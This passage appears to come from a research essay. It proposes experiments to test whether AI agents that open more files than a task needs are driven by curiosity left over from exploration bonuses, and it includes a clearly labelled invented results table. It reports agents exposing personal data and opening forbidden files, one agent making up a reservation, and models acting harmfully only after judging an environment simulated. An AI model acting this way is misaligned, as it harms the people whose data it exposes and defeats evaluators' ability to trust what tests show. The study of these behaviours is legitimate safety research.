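Zhang and colleagues told five of the agents to protect listed categories of personal data. Exposure fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than half of the original exposure remained for every agent. The instruction could have made the agents write narrower requests, judge relevance more strictly or take fewer risks, so we can't tell from these results why exposure fell.

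PrivacyPeek also does not show that agents find forbidden material attractive. In 44 of its tasks, the sensitive text contained a confidentiality warning. Five agents had higher exposure rates on these tasks than on the rest, and the other five had lower rates. A single task changes the rate on the 44 by 2.3 percentage points, and the two groups of tasks differed in other ways. An agent would often have seen the warning only after retrieving the text, too late to affect its choice.

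The four explanations do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should reduce the excess | Would the agent pay to open a new file that it knows is useless? |
|---|---|---|
| The broad request is easiest | Making the narrow request just as easy | No |
| It misjudges relevance | Labelling files accurately | No |
| It pursues the task recklessly | Providing a working route to the answer | No |
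| It wants the information | Leaving it nothing new to learn | Yes, if the price is low enough |

An exploratory habit could also make an agent pay for useless files, so a good test must rule that out as well.

### Ability is different from inclination

An agent may leave useless files alone only because it can't find them. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), an early set of tests for language-model agents, includes two knowledge-seeking tasks. In one, the agent must answer questions by searching a Linux computer. In the other, it explores the computer freely, knowing that questions will follow. No model at the time passed the hardest versions of the MISR tests, but models have improved greatly since.

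Both tasks measure skill at finding useful information. Even free exploration was useful, because the agent expected questions. An evaluator could adapt the second task by giving the agent a different job and telling it truthfully that no questions will follow. The evaluator could then use the original version to check that the agent can find the material.

### A test that separates the explanations

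The test needs two groups of agents that start with the same weights and learn the same task. One group also receives an exploration bonus for opening unfamiliar files. The designers then remove the bonus and train both groups for the same additional time on the task reward alone. Each group should contain several separately trained agents, because two training runs with identical settings can produce different behaviour.

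After training, the evaluators stop updating the weights and vary three things:

- **Usefulness.** A file either contains something that improves the agent's answer or contains nothing that could.
- **Cost.** Opening the file is either free or reduces the task score.
- **Permission.** The rules either allow the agent to open the file or forbid it, although the agent could still do so.

This gives eight combinations. The most revealing is a useless file that the agent is allowed to open, but opening it carries a penalty. An agent that pursues only the task has no reason to open it. Changing the permission shows whether the agent respects limits. A reckless agent might open a forbidden file that would help it finish the task, but it would have no reason to open one it knew was useless.

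The test works only if the agent knows which files are useless. The evaluators should label every file accurately and check that the agent uses the labels to find useful files. They should also make requesting one file as easy as requesting all of them. Otherwise, the agent might open useless files because it misjudged them or because the broad request was simpler.

The agent must also have learned to respond to the penalty. A penalty announced during the test means nothing to a game-playing network that has never encountered one. But if the designers penalise gathering useless files during training, they may train away the behaviour they want to measure. They can instead teach the penalty through another action, such as pressing a button that only loses points. If an agent keeps pressing the button in the test, gathering files despite the penalty is weak evidence of curiosity.

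An agent might open files because it still expects an exploration bonus that has ended. Evaluators should therefore tell a language model that the bonus has ended and check that it believes this. A game-playing agent needs enough experience without the bonus to learn that exploring no longer earns extra reward.

### An invented example

The following agents and results are invented. An office agent answers questions about a company's orders and earns 1 for a right answer. Without the order record it is right 50% of the time, and with the record 90%. Opening any file costs 0.02, so opening the record is worth

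0.9 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.38

The same computer holds ten old letters by the company's founder. They are accurately labeled as irrelevant to any order, so opening one lowers the agent's expected score by 0.02.

The table shows how many of the ten letters each agent opens on average. One agent never received an exploration bonus. The other two did, and they represent two possible effects of it:

| Situation | Never had a bonus | Bonus left a habit | Bonus left a terminal drive |
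|---|---|---|---|
| New letters, free | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| New letters, 0.02 each | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| New letters, 0.10 each | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Copies of letters it has just read, 0.02 each | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| New letters in an unfamiliar kind of folder, 0.02 each | 0 | 1 | 5 |

All three agents open the order record, so all three have learned to seek useful information. The agent without a bonus opens one letter when there is no penalty for doing so, perhaps by chance, and opens none when there is any penalty.

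An agent that opens letters out of habit opens six whatever the penalty, even if it has already read them. It nearly stops opening them when the folder looks different.

The last column shows the pattern that would indicate a terminal drive for knowledge. The agent gives up task reward for letters it knows can't help. It buys fewer as the price rises, doesn't buy copies, and looks for new letters in an unfamiliar place. Buying five letters lowers its average score by 0.10, from 0.88 to 0.78.

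The prices also measure how strong the drive is. If a letter is worth v to the agent apart from the task, the agent should open it when v is greater than the price. This agent acts as if five of the letters were each worth between 0.02 and 0.10, and the other five less than 0.02.

Only the comparison between the groups can show that the bonus caused the drive. If the agents without a bonus also paid for new letters, the drive would probably have come from something both groups shared. In a language model, the shared source could be the human writing it learned from before reinforcement learning.

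If the agent with a curiosity drive left forbidden letters alone, it would waste some task reward but follow the rules. It would be much more worrying if it gave up reward to open forbidden letters.

Real results would be less clear-cut. Suppose agents without a bonus open a useless file in 2% of tasks, and agents that once had a bonus do so in 5%. Each group would need about 600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even that figure assumes the tasks are independent, but tasks done by the same trained agent are all affected by the quirks of its training. Training more agents separately would therefore help more than giving the same few agents more tasks.

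### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have made this comparison. PrivacyPeek compares finished models whose training differed in many ways, and its agents lost no task reward by opening extra files. Jha and colleagues varied whether an error blocked the task, but they didn't penalize agents for gathering useless information. Pathak and colleagues ran a curiosity-trained policy on new *Super Mario Bros.* levels without a bonus, but the policy had no other task to give up.

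Researchers could afford a small version of this test by using simple game-playing agents, or the small open language models on which others have already tested exploration bonuses. A positive result would show that a bonus can leave an agent with a drive to gather more than its task needs. Finding no such drive would be weaker evidence about larger models, which may understand more about what files contain and how to reach them.

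Larger models may also recognise that they are being tested. In the joint institute test, an agent that couldn't open a booking site decided it was in a demonstration and made up a reservation. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying those results to the real world. An agent might ignore the founder's letters during a test and open them during real work, or do the opposite.

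A company that buys a finished agent can't retrain it without the bonus, but it can still vary what the agent must give up to get useless files, offer copies and change the folders. These tests could reveal a drive for knowledge without showing where it came from. The company can also reduce excess gathering before it knows the cause. Zhang and colleagues recommend tools that return only approved fields, and checks that run before the agent receives any data. Someone other than the agent, such as the responsible manager working with a privacy reviewer, should decide what each task needs.
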